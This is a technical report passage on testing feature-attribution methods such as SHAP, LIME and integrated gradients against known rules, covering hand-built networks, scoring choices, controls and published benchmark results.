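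Because the rule has few features, the tester can also list the trained network's own outputs for all 16 instances and compute the pivotal features, sufficient sets or Shapley values from that list. For the network above, the reference becomes {A}, so an explanation method is no longer faulted for the network's failure to follow the rule. But with only one relevant feature, the tester can't check whether a method handles sometimes relevant features, so a network that follows the intended rule is still worth getting.

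### Accurate networks that missed part of the rule

A study from JURIX 2021, a conference on AI and law, shows how far accuracy can mislead. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, used a fictional welfare rule that Bench-Capon had written in 1993. A pensioner gets a benefit for visiting a patient in hospital if six conditions hold:

1. The pensioner is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
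2. The pensioner has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The pensioner is the patient's spouse.
4. The pensioner is not absent from the UK.
5. The pensioner has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away for an out-patient.

The rule uses 12 features, and the data contain 52 more that are noise. Half of the people in each data set are eligible. The data sets differ in how the other half fail. In type A, each condition accounts for an equal share of the failures and the remaining features are random, so most ineligible people fail several conditions. In type B, each ineligible person fails exactly one condition.

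To find out what the networks had learned, Steging and colleagues used a separate test set for a single condition. Everyone in it satisfies the other five conditions, and the features that determine the chosen condition take their full range of values. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks scored similarly.

| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age and gender only | Patient type and distance only |
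|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 people | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| Type B, 2,400 people | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| Type A, 50,000 people | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| Type B, 50,000 people | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

On type A data, a model that uses only four of the six conditions can reach 98.95% accuracy. The first network scored almost exactly that, and it did little better than guessing on the two conditions that have their own test sets. The distance condition is a form of XOR, so neither patient type nor distance is informative alone. It also rarely decides the label in type A data, because someone who fails it has usually failed another condition too.

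A network trained on type B data has to learn each condition, because each ineligible person fails only one. With the training set still at 2,400 examples, accuracy on the distance condition rose from 50% to 86%. Accuracy on the type A test fell slightly, so a tester who used only that test would have chosen the worse network.

Steging and colleagues then ran SHAP and LIME on the networks. For the small type A network, gender and patient type were not among SHAP's top 20 features, and distance scored about as high as noise, so SHAP exposed the gap. For the large type A network, SHAP gave patient type and distance high scores, although the network classified only 64% of the dedicated test set correctly. Steging and colleagues count this as a failure by SHAP to detect the faulty reasoning.

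That SHAP result may be correct. The network did better than chance on the distance condition, so it probably used both features, but in the wrong way. Importance scores can be correct without showing how a model combines the features.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give a more extreme example. They trained a network on just two images, one with a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top-left edge, and the other with a circle in the centre and another near the lower-right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and it was still 100% accurate when shown only the edge shapes, but only 50% accurate when shown only the central shapes. They conclude that it had completely ignored the centre. Labels alone can't establish that, because the central shape might still have shifted the network's score without changing the label. The experiment proves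 that a network can reach perfect training accuracy while missing half of the intended features, but with one image per class it can't show how often that happens.

### Checking a trained network

For the running rule, the tester can compare the network with the full truth table. With a larger rule, or as a quick diagnosis, a few targeted checks find the common faults:

1. Measure accuracy separately for S = 1 and S = 0.
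2. Flip S at instances where A and B differ. The output should change every time.
3. Flip N. The output should never change.

The table applies these checks to the rule and to three networks that the earlier complications might produce. S is balanced in the last two rows.

| Training data and resulting network | Accuracy where S = 1 | Accuracy where S = 0 | Output changes when S flips, A and B differing | Output changes when N flips |
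|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any data, network follows the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| S = 1 in 90% of instances, network outputs A | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B copies A, network outputs A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| N copies A, network uses N instead of A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Measuring accuracy on each branch of the rule exposes only one of the three faulty networks. When one feature copies another, the network makes no mistakes on any instance that occurs, so the tester has to construct instances where the two features differ.

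These checks concern labels, but most attribution methods explain the network's score. A network might output 0.97 when N = 0 and 0.95 when N = 1, in which case the label is the same but a small non-zero attribution for N would be correct. The tester should also record the largest difference between the network's score and the rule's output over all 16 instances. If this difference is δ, each expected output in the Shapley formula is off by at most δ. Each step in the formula subtracts one expected output from another, so each Shapley value is off by at most 2δ. A network within 0.01 of the table has Shapley values within 0.02 of the reference, and the tester can ignore errors of that size. Gradient methods have no such guarantee, because a derivative can be large where the output barely changes.

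The easiest way to pass the checks is to train on all 16 instances equally often, whatever input distribution the test will use later. Holding out instances has no benefit, because the purpose is to obtain a known model, not to measure generalisation.

### Scoring only the instances the network gets right

Some testers accept an imperfect network and exclude its mistakes. Katakam (2026) does this in *AGOP-IxG*, which compares five attribution methods, including his own. The benchmark has three tasks, each with 5,000 instances, 20 features and three classes. Each class's score is the output of a formula plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

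- In the linear task, each score is a weighted sum of the same five features.
- In the sparse task, the scores combine five features through sines, cosines, squares and products.
- In the interaction task, they use six features, mostly in products such as x₀x₁ + x₂.

The other 14 or 15 features are noise. The reference explanation multiplies each feature's value (in the linear task, the value minus its average) by the slope of the noise-free formula. Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on each task. The networks' test accuracies were 92.1%, 85.1% and 84.0%. He scored the methods only on correctly classified instances, reasoning that a network may use different features when it is wrong.

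His own method starts from the gradient g of the predicted class's score. It multiplies g by a matrix M that averages the products of gradients over the n training instances,

M = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

after removing the directions in which M is weakest. It then multiplies each component of the result by the feature's distance from its average. The table gives the rank correlation with the reference (higher is better), followed by the share of the total score that fell on noise features (lower is better). Spreading the score evenly over all the features would put 0.70 to 0.75 on noise.

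| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707, 0.066 | 0.516, 0.244 | 0.534, 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642, 0.160 | 0.511, 0.409 | 0.466, 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559, 0.245 | 0.403, 0.453 | 0.432, 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521, 0.299 | 0.400, 0.461 | 0.431, 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696, 0.172 | 0.358, 0.619 | 0.230, 0.629 |

AGOP-IxG led on both measures in every task. On a third measure, overlap with the reference's top features, LIME led in the linear task and SHAP led by 0.001 in the sparse task.

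Excluding mistakes removes instances where the network certainly departed from its label, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the network followed the rule. In the earlier example, where the network outputs A, the filter keeps 95% of the instances, and the network ignores S in all of them. The true explanation {A} rises only from 70% to 72%, while the false explanation {S, A} rises from 95% to 97%. The filter also removes every instance with S = 0 in which A and B differ, which would have revealed the fault.

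Label noise makes the filter harder to justify. Katakam attributes the errors in the sparse and interaction tasks to label noise. If that is right, the network followed the noise-free formula at the excluded instances and the labels did not, so there was no reason to exclude those instances. Comparing the network's predictions with the noise-free formula would have avoided the problem.

Noise also probably does not explain all the errors. Katakam points out that the network was 100% accurate on its training data. Those labels contained noise too, so the network must have memorised labels that contradict the formula, and it may have used the noise features to do so. In that case, some of the credit that SHAP gave to noise features was correct. AGOP-IxG pulls each explanation towards the features that matter across the whole training set. This improves its score against a reference taken from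 the formula, whether or not the network used noise features at the instance in question. The benchmark therefore shows that AGOP-IxG recovers the formula better than the other methods, but not that it describes the network better.

### Setting the weights by hand

A hand-built network removes the doubt about what the model computes. The basic part is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which most modern networks use in some form. For binary features, ReLU(S + A − 1) is 1 only if S and A are both 1, so it works as an AND gate. Here are two differentiable models of the running rule, the first of which multiplies features together, as some networks with gates do:

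- F₁ = S·A + (1 − S)·B
- F₂ = ReLU(S + A − 1) + ReLU(B − 2S)

Both give the correct output for every instance. When S = 1, the second term of F₂ is 0 and the first equals A. When S = 0, the first term is 0 and the second equals B.

We apply integrated gradients at S = A = B = 1, with a baseline of zero. Along the path, all three features equal t, which rises from 0 to 1.

For F₁, the derivative with respect to S is A − B, which is 0 all along the path. The derivative with respect to A is S, which equals t on the path and averages 1/2. The derivative with respect to B is 1 − S, which equals 1 − t and also averages 1/2.

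For F₂, the first term is ReLU(2t − 1). It is active only in the second half of the path, where its derivative is 1 with respect to both S and A, so each gets 1/2. The second term is ReLU(−t), which is never active, so B gets 0.

| Feature | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1/2 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 |

Both columns add up to 1, as they should. A tester who had built only F₁ might report that integrated gradients overlooks the selector and credits the inactive branch, while one who had built only F₂ would report that it finds the executed path. Both columns are calculated correctly, since the truth table doesn't determine how the models behave between 0 and 1. The two models disagree at four of the 16 instances, those where S and B are both 1.

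Changing the weights alone can give almost any split of the credit. If the first term of F₂ becomes ReLU(A + cS − c), with c at least 1, the truth table stays the same. At S = A = B = 1, S scores c/(c + 1) and A scores 1/(c + 1). With c = 9, S scores 0.9 and A scores 0.1.

The tester should also avoid paths that run along a corner of a ReLU. Replacing B − 2S with B − S in F₂ still gives the right truth table, but B − S is 0 along the whole path, and ReLU has no unique derivative at 0. If the software sets the derivative to 0, the scores for S, A and B are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If it sets it to 1, they are −1/2, 1/2 and 1.

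A gradient method therefore needs two references, one for the network and one for the rule. Comparing the method's scores with the network's reference, which is computed exactly from the network's formula, shows whether the software works. Comparing them with the rule's reference shows whether they are a reliable guide to the rule, and for this the tester should build at least two networks with the same truth table. For exact Shapley values, one reference is enough if hidden features take only the values 0 and 1, because every model with the same truth table then has the Shapley values already computed from that table.

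### A hand-built image classifier

Lee and colleagues avoid the blame problem by pairing their test data with hand-built networks. Zhang and colleagues do the same at the scale of an image classifier. Their main network finds the most common colour among coloured patches on a plain background. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half the parameter count of ResNet-8, a small standard image network.

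The network combines simple detectors. For whole numbers, ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the "greater than 5" detector from the "greater than 4" detector gives a detector for exactly 5. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds the three matching detectors, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which gives an AND gate with three inputs. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every patch pixel affects the result, so the reference explanation contains all of them, with a positive sign for the colour being explained and a negative sign for the others.

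Zhang and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 with the F₁ measure, which combines how much of the attribution falls on the right pixels with how many of those pixels it covers. They counted 0.5 as a pass.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for networks | Passes if signs are ignored, fails on positive or negative pixels taken separately |
| LIME, which scores whole image segments | Passes or fails depending on the program that divides the image |
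| Integrated gradients | Passes with the background colour as the baseline, fails with black |
| Occlusion, which covers parts of the image | Passes with the background colour as the baseline, fails with black |
| GradCAM, IBA and ExPerturb, which produce smooth maps | Pass on positive pixels, against a smoothed reference |

The background was a very dark grey, with all three colour values at 20, so black is only slightly different. Part of the gain from matching the baseline to the background is automatic, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. Every background pixel therefore scores exactly 0, so the tester's choice of baseline in effect determines which pixels the method ignores.

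The usual approximation of integrated gradients can fail on hand-built detectors. For example, suppose a detector responds only when a pixel's three values differ from orange (255, 127, 0) by less than 1 in total. Between the grey baseline (20, 20, 20) and an orange pixel, the values change by 235, 107 and 20, a total of 362, so the detector responds only in the last 1/362 of the path. A sum over 50 or 100 evenly spaced points would have at most its endpoint in that stretch, so the tester should check that the scores add up to the change in output.

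Zhang and colleagues used a second version of the network to test checks that insert or delete pixels and measure the output. In this version, any colour that is neither a target nor the background sends random signals into the later layers, much as a trained network may react unpredictably to unfamiliar images. They ranked the attribution methods by each check and compared the rankings with those from the known reference. Adding the random signals reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion and from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion. This supports Sundararajan and colleagues' objection about damaged images, although the size of the effect depends on the design of the random signals.

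They define a method as faithful for a class of models only if it reaches the pass mark on every model in the class. Failing on one hand-built network is therefore enough to show that a method is not faithful for a class containing that network, but passing on it proves little about the other models in the class. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, even though they also built versions with irregular weights. A tester can partly address this by running the same method on a trained network that passes the checks above. If the method queries only 0/1 inputs and computes exact Shapley values, its scores on the two networks should agree to within the 2δ margin, and a larger difference points to a fault in the software.

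## Scoring explanations and setting controls

The tester now has a model that follows the rule and a reference explanation for every instance. Scoring a method's explanations against these references involves choices that can change the result. On the running rule, for example, the same set of exact Shapley values can have a precision of 58% or 100%, depending on how the tester converts them into a list of features.

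The examples below use the executed path as the reference, so the correct answer is {S, A} when S = 1 and {S, B} when S = 0. The active feature is whichever of A and B supplies the output, and the other is inactive.

### From scores to a set

The executed path is a set of features, but an attribution gives every feature a score, so the tester has to decide which features count as selected. The tester can select the k features with the largest absolute scores, or every feature whose absolute score is above a threshold.

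Taking the top k assumes that every decision depends on the same number of features and that the tester knows that number. Both are true of the running rule, where k = 2, but nobody would know k for a real model. A fixed k also means selecting k features even when the method has given only one a non-zero score.

A threshold lets the number of picks vary, but it requires scores to be comparable between instances and between methods. LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales, so a threshold of 0.2 may be strict for one and lenient for the other. The tester can set the threshold as a fraction of each instance's largest score, but then even pure noise produces at least one pick.

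The exact Shapley values of the running rule show how much this matters. In absolute value, the active feature always scores 3/8, the inactive one scores 1/8 and N scores 0. S scores 1/4 where A and B differ and 0 where they agree. The table lists the features picked when S = 1 and the average precision (the share of picks that are correct) over all instances.

| Conversion | Picks where A and B differ | Picks where A and B agree | Average precision |
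|---|---|---|---|
| Every score above 0 | S, A, B | A, B | 7/12 |
| Top two | S, A | A, B | 3/4 |
| Every score above 0.2 | S, A | A | 1 |

All three conversions find the same share of the correct features, 3/4, because none of them can recover S where its score is 0.

Signs and ties cause errors that are easy to miss. At S = 1, A = 0, B = 1 the output is 0, and the scores are −1/4 for S, −3/8 for A, 1/8 for B and 0 for N. A program that sorts these without taking absolute values picks B and N, the two wrong features. Where A and B agree, S and N both score 0, so they tie for third place if the tester takes the top three. If the program breaks ties by column order and S is the first column, it always picks S and recall looks perfect, even though the scores don't distinguish S from N. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

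### Measures for sets

For one instance, let P be the set of picked features and R the reference.

- Precision is the share of picks that are correct, |P ∩ R| / |P|.
- Recall is the share of correct features that the method picked, |P ∩ R| / |R|.
- The false discovery rate is the share of picks that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. If a method picks nothing, precision is undefined and the usual convention sets the false discovery rate to 0, so the tester should report how often this happens.
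- Exact match is 1 if P = R and 0 otherwise.
- Selector recall is the share of instances at which the method picks S. Some published tests of selection methods report it too.

The tester averages each measure over the instances. Unlike the share of correct feature judgments used earlier, precision and recall don't count the irrelevant features that an explanation correctly leaves out. A method that always answers {S, A} therefore keeps a precision and recall of 3/4 no matter how many irrelevant features the tester adds to the running rule.

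The next table gives the results for four answers when all 16 instances are equally likely.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Exact match | Selector recall | Active feature picked | Inactive feature picked | N picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always {S, A, B} | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always {S, A} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
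| Top two exact Shapley values | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Of the six possible pairs, one matches the reference, four share one feature with it, and one shares none, so a random pair contains one correct feature on average.

The answer {S, A, B} always contains both correct features and one wrong one, so it has perfect recall despite the error. Recall should never be reported alone, because a method can get a perfect score by picking almost every feature.

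The answer {S, A} is exactly right when S = 1 and has one correct feature out of two when S = 0. The two features with the highest Shapley values are exactly right when A and B differ. When A and B agree, those two features are A and B, and only one of them is correct.

### Separate results for each kind of feature and each branch

The last two rows of that table have the same average precision, recall and exact match, although one method gives a fixed answer for every instance and the other calculates exact Shapley values for each one. They differ in the columns for individual kinds of feature. The fixed answer always finds the selector and finds the active feature half the time, while the Shapley values always find the active feature and find the selector half the time.

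A tester should therefore report at least the recall for always relevant features, the pick rates for sometimes relevant features when they are active and when they are inactive, and the pick rate for irrelevant features. For sometimes relevant features, the informative number is the gap between the two pick rates. This gap is 0 for all three answers that ignore the instance, 1/2 for the top two Shapley values, and 1 for a perfect method.

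Each branch also needs its own exact-match score, because a rare branch distorts the overall score just as it distorted the share of correct feature judgments. With S = 1 in 90% of instances, always answering {S, A} is exactly right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the top two Shapley values. Always answering {S, A} scores 100% where S = 1 and 0% where S = 0, while the Shapley values score 50% in both branches. If the tester wants a single number, the unweighted average of the two branch scores is 50% for both methods, which at least removes the advantage of always guessing the common branch.

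Some measures don't show when an explanation misses the selector. DFKI lists the pointing game, common in tests on images, which checks only whether the highest-scoring feature is a correct one. The exact Shapley values get 100% on the running rule because the active feature always has the largest score, even though S scores 0 at half the instances. Another common measure is the share of the total absolute score that falls on correct features. That share is 5/6 where A and B differ and 3/4 where they agree, and the 3/4 doesn't show that S, one of the two correct features, scored 0.

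When the reference allows several correct answers, the tester should compare the picked features with each one and keep the best result, taking precision and recall from the same comparison. Where A and B agree, {A, B} is a minimal sufficient set, so if minimal sufficient sets were the reference, the features with the top two Shapley values would be exactly right at all 16 instances, while the fixed answer {S, A} would still score 1/2.

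### Comparing scores with scores

Converting scores to a set discards their order, signs and sizes. If the reference is also numerical, the tester can compare those directly. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the reference's top K features that are also in the method's top K. Sign agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same sign, rank agreement requires the same position, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare whole rankings. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings.

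None of these measures accounts for the size of the scores. To include size, the tester can treat the scores as a vector and measure its distance from the reference vector. Cosine distance depends only on direction. It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors, so it also depends on their lengths.

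The exact Shapley values at S = 1, A = 1, B = 0 are 1/4 for S, 3/8 for A, −1/8 for B and 0 for N. The table shows how altered versions of these values score on five measures. The agreement measures use the top three features.

| Alteration | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | Rank agreement | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
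| B's sign reversed | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Scores of S and A exchanged | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| N given 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

No single column shows all four errors clearly. Giving N a small score barely changes any column, although it may be the most serious error if the test is meant to show that a method ignores unused features. The tester should therefore report the largest absolute score for N separately. Rank correlation is too sensitive to small scores when a rule has many irrelevant features. Their reference scores are all 0, so any order among them is arbitrary, and a method that gives them tiny random scores can have a much lower correlation as a result.

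### Tests against additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, took their numerical reference from models that are sums of separate terms. For the model x₁² + 3x₂, the contribution of x₁ is x₁² and the contribution of x₂ is 3x₂. They extended the work in Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*

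There is no obvious way to divide the contribution of a term such as x₁x₂ between its features, so Carmichael and Scheirer group features that share a term and compare only the group's total. With this scoring alone, an explanation that treated all the features as one group would automatically be right. They therefore also report how closely the explanation's groups overlap with the model's terms, so that readers can see when a perfect score is uninformative.

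They generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of them unused, and with terms that combine up to three features. They discarded 16 formulas that produced invalid numbers. The inputs were independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. They also trained additive models and additive neural networks on four real data sets, covering house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits.

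The tests covered SHAP, LIME and three other methods. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that uses conditional averages, MAPLE fits local linear models using a random forest, and partial dependence fixes one feature and averages the model's output over the data.

| Method | Synthetic models it could explain | Average cosine distance on real data, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 91% | 0.000 and 0.049 |
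| SHAPR | 40% | 0.111 and 0.209 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.062 and 0.949 |
| MAPLE | 80% | 0.270 and 0.962 |
| Partial dependence | 82% | 0.278 and 0.821 |

On the synthetic models, every method's error grew with the number of features and interactions, and SHAP did best. LIME and MAPLE swapped places in the ranking when Carmichael and Scheirer switched from cosine to Euclidean distance.

LIME appeared to improve as the number of features rose only because its average excluded the harder models, on which it failed. A tester should report failures next to the scores, or compare methods only on models that all of them could explain.

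SHAP leads partly because of how the reference is defined. Shapley values within a group add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. Exact Shapley values would therefore have no error on any of these models, with or without interactions. The SHAP program's errors must come from estimation, and it worked from a summary of only 100 background points. Carmichael and Scheirer mainly blame the methods' assumptions, such as feature independence, but the features in their synthetic data were independent.

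LIME is at a disadvantage for a similar reason. The test multiplies LIME's coefficient for a feature by the feature's value and compares the product with the feature's contribution. For the model x², the slope at x = 1 is 2, so a perfect local line gives a product of 2, but the contribution is 1. The test marks LIME wrong even though its slope is correct.

This design is also unsuitable for the running rule. The rule is S·A + (1 − S)·B, and S appears in both terms, so all three features would go into one group. The test would check only the sum of their scores, so it could not show whether a method had found the selector.

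### When the reference decides the winner

A reference is circular if it uses the same formula as one of the methods being compared. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, trained a logistic regression on each of eight data sets and used its coefficients as the reference explanation. The table gives part of their results for HELOC, a set of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 23 features.

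| Method | Feature agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gradient averaged over nearby points (SmoothGrad) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.002 |

SHAP seems to do little better than chance at picking features. The perfect scores follow from algebra, however. A logistic regression with coefficients wᵢ predicts a probability p, and its gradient is

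∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · wᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient always has the same order and signs as the coefficients. Averaging gradients over several points doesn't change this. Integrated gradients normally multiplies the average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, but Agarwal and colleagues turned that multiplication off.

SHAP measures how far each feature moves a prediction from the average, while a linear model's coefficients measure how much the output would change if a feature changed, so the two can rank features differently. Suppose the log odds are 3x₁ + x₂, both features average 0.5, and the instance is x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1. The coefficients are 3 and 1, which puts x₁ first. The Shapley values of the log odds are 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which puts x₂ first. Both rankings are correct for what they measure.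 With Shapley values as the reference, exact SHAP would score 1.000 and the gradient would score lower.

Agarwal and colleagues use the results to illustrate how the benchmark can expose the limitations of explanation methods. Carmichael and Scheirer object to earlier tests that scored LIME and SHAP against coefficients, because SHAP outputs contributions and LIME's coefficients apply to rescaled data.

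The benchmark's other faithfulness measure also rewards ranking features by their coefficients, so it isn't independent support for the gradient methods. It adds a little random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. In a logistic regression, the effect of a small amount of noise is roughly proportional to the coefficient. On HELOC, the average change was 0.076 for the three methods with perfect scores and 0.045 for SHAP.

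The coefficients are also the same for every instance. A program that always returned them would score 1.000, so the test cannot show whether a method adapts to the instance. The synthetic data in *OpenXAI* could have tested this, because they consist of ten clusters and a different set of features determines the label in each. But Agarwal and colleagues used the coefficients of a single logistic regression as the reference for these data, and for their neural networks they reported only measures that need no reference.

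A circular comparison can be useful for finding software errors, as when a tester checks a Shapley program's output against exact Shapley values. But using those same values to rank methods designed to measure something else is misleading. Before running the tests, the tester can work out which methods would score perfectly by definition, and either leave them out of the ranking or label their scores as software checks.

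### Controls

Random explanations provide a baseline for judging other scores, and they can also reveal errors in the scoring. Agarwal and colleagues describe averaging feature agreement over every possible K. With 23 features, a random top K contains K/23 of the correct features on average, so random explanations should score about 0.52, but they report 0.149. Averaging over K = 1 to 6 would give 0.152, so the published figures probably cover only the top quarter of the features. Their figure of 0.188 for the Adult Income data, which have 13 features, is also close to the 0.192 expected under this explanation. A tester who calculates the random score by hand before running the program will notice such a difference immediately.

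Fixed answers, which list the same features for every instance, test whether a good score requires using the instance. The tester should include the best fixed answer of each size and the set of all features the rule ever uses. For two features on the running rule, the best fixed answer is {S, A} or {S, B}. If a method can't beat these fixed answers, the test has not shown that it can follow the selector.

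If a method uses sampling, as LIME and most SHAP programs do, the tester runs it several times on the same instance with different seeds and reports the spread of the results. Agarwal and colleagues set the seed to 0 for every method, which makes their results reproducible but does not measure that spread.

The tester can check whether explanations depend on the model by altering the rule. One way is to swap the branches, so that the model outputs B when S = 1 and A when S = 0. A method that follows the model should now pick the other branch feature at instances where it previously picked the right one. The tester has to compare the explanations instance by instance, because always answering {S, A} gets an average score of 3/4 under both rules. Replacing A with N in the rule is a stronger check. The correct answer becomes {S, N} or {S, B}, so the fixed answer {S, A} drops to a precision of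 1/2 and never matches exactly. This replacement would also expose a method that had avoided N only because of N's position in the table.

The tester should fix all settings before scoring, including k, the threshold, the baseline and the number of samples. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that in practice people can adjust settings until the explanations "look right", and they mostly used default settings, without tuning. Defaults may be unfair to a method that needs tuning, so a reasonable alternative is to tune every method on one rule and score it on another.

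Random answers can look good if a tester chooses settings after seeing the scores. Picking a random pair at each instance matches the reference at 2.7 of the 16 instances on average. If the tester tries 20 seeds and keeps the best, there is about a 91% chance that the best seed matches at five or more instances.

### How many instances

If the tester draws n instances independently, the standard error of an average score is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores for single instances. For a yes-or-no measure such as exact match, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average score. With p = 1/2 and 1,000 instances, it is 0.016, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 percentage points either way. If only 100 of those instances are in the rare branch, the interval for that branch extends about 10 points either way. When two methods explain the same instances,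 the tester should take the difference between their scores at each instance and calculate the standard error of the average difference.

The running rule has only 16 possible instances, so the tester doesn't need to sample them. A deterministic method always gives the same explanation for the same instance, so running it once on all 16 gives its exact score, and drawing 1,000 instances would only add noise. For a method with randomness, the tester can run all 16 instances with each of R seeds, then divide the standard deviation of the R average scores by √R to get the standard error.

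An error bar covers only what the tester varied. Agarwal and colleagues calculated theirs over 1,000 test instances with one model and one seed, so a value of ±0.00 doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different seed or a retrained model. To support a claim about networks trained on a rule, the tester has to train several and count each network as one sample. Five networks with 1,000 explanations each provide five independent results. An average can also hide a few very bad explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that in high-stakes uses, a method is only as useful as its worst explanation, so they also show each method's worst one.

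## How existing methods have scored

Few published tests separate all three classes of feature. The XAI-TRIS images and Katakam's benchmark for AGOP-IxG contain irrelevant features but no selector, so they can't be used to test whether a method finds the feature that decides which others matter. Most of the evidence on selectors comes from instance-wise feature selection methods, which researchers have tested on rules with a selector since 2018.

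### Eleven features, one of them a selector

L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) each train two neural networks together. The first sees the whole instance and chooses which features to reveal. The papers call it a selector, but this report calls it a picker to avoid confusion with selector features such as S. The second, the predictor, predicts the label from the revealed features, with the others masked. L2X fixes the maximum number of revealed features, k, in advance. INVASE instead subtracts a penalty λ from the training score for each revealed feature.

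Both methods were first tested on synthetic data in which one feature, x₁₁, chooses the formula for the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, used three such data sets to check whether the methods report x₁₁. Each instance has eleven independent features drawn from a bell curve centred at 0. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + f), where f is one of three functions:

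- f_A = exp(x₁x₂)
- f_B = exp(x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4)
- f_C = exp(−10 sin(0.2x₇) + |x₈| + x₉ + exp(−x₁₀) − 2.4)

In the first data set, the label comes from f_A if x₁₁ is negative and from f_B otherwise. The second data set switches between f_A and f_C, and the third between f_B and f_C. So x₁₁ is always relevant in the weaker sense, the features in the two branches are sometimes relevant, and the rest are irrelevant. In the first data set, the correct answer for an instance with negative x₁₁ is {x₁, x₂, x₁₁}.

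Jethani and colleagues compared L2X and INVASE with their own method, REAL-X, which trains the predictor separately. They also built a control, BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the two networks together. The training and test sets each had 10,000 instances. The table gives percentages for the three data sets in order.

| Method | Selector recall | Recall of all relevant features | False discovery rate |
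|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100.0, 100.0, 100.0 | 98.4, 96.7, 93.5 | 10.7, 6.3, 2.6 |
| L2X | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | 78.5, 81.1, 81.0 | 22.0, 20.2, 19.0 |
| INVASE | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | 80.6, 80.4, 86.3 | 1.3, 3.1, 1.1 |
| BASE-X | 35.0, 24.5, 27.2 | 84.7, 75.6, 83.5 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.1 |

L2X's selector recall was worse than chance on the first two data sets, where k was 4. Four features drawn at random from eleven would include x₁₁ 36% of the time. BASE-X did about as badly, which suggests that joint training is the cause, since BASE-X and REAL-X otherwise work the same way.

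The overall recall does not show most of this. A method that found every branch feature but never picked x₁₁ would still have an average recall of 73% on the first two data sets and 80% on the third. INVASE's 80% therefore looks like the result of occasional misses spread across the features, although the feature it misses most often is x₁₁, the one that matters for every instance. INVASE also has a false discovery rate of at most 3.1%, so it would rank above REAL-X on precision alone.

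### How a picker hides the selector

To see why joint training has this effect on the running rule, suppose the picker reveals only A when S = 1 and only B when S = 0.

1. The picker reads S, because it sees the whole instance.
2. It reveals one feature and hides the other three.
3. The predictor sees a value in A's position or in B's position, and learns to copy whichever value it sees.
4. The prediction is always right, and the explanation contains one feature instead of two.

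The two networks together still use S for every instance, but only to choose which feature to reveal, so a reader of the explanation won't see it. Jethani and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a rule is a tree whose branches use different sets of features. The best solution under a penalty on the number of features leaves out the features that only choose the branch.

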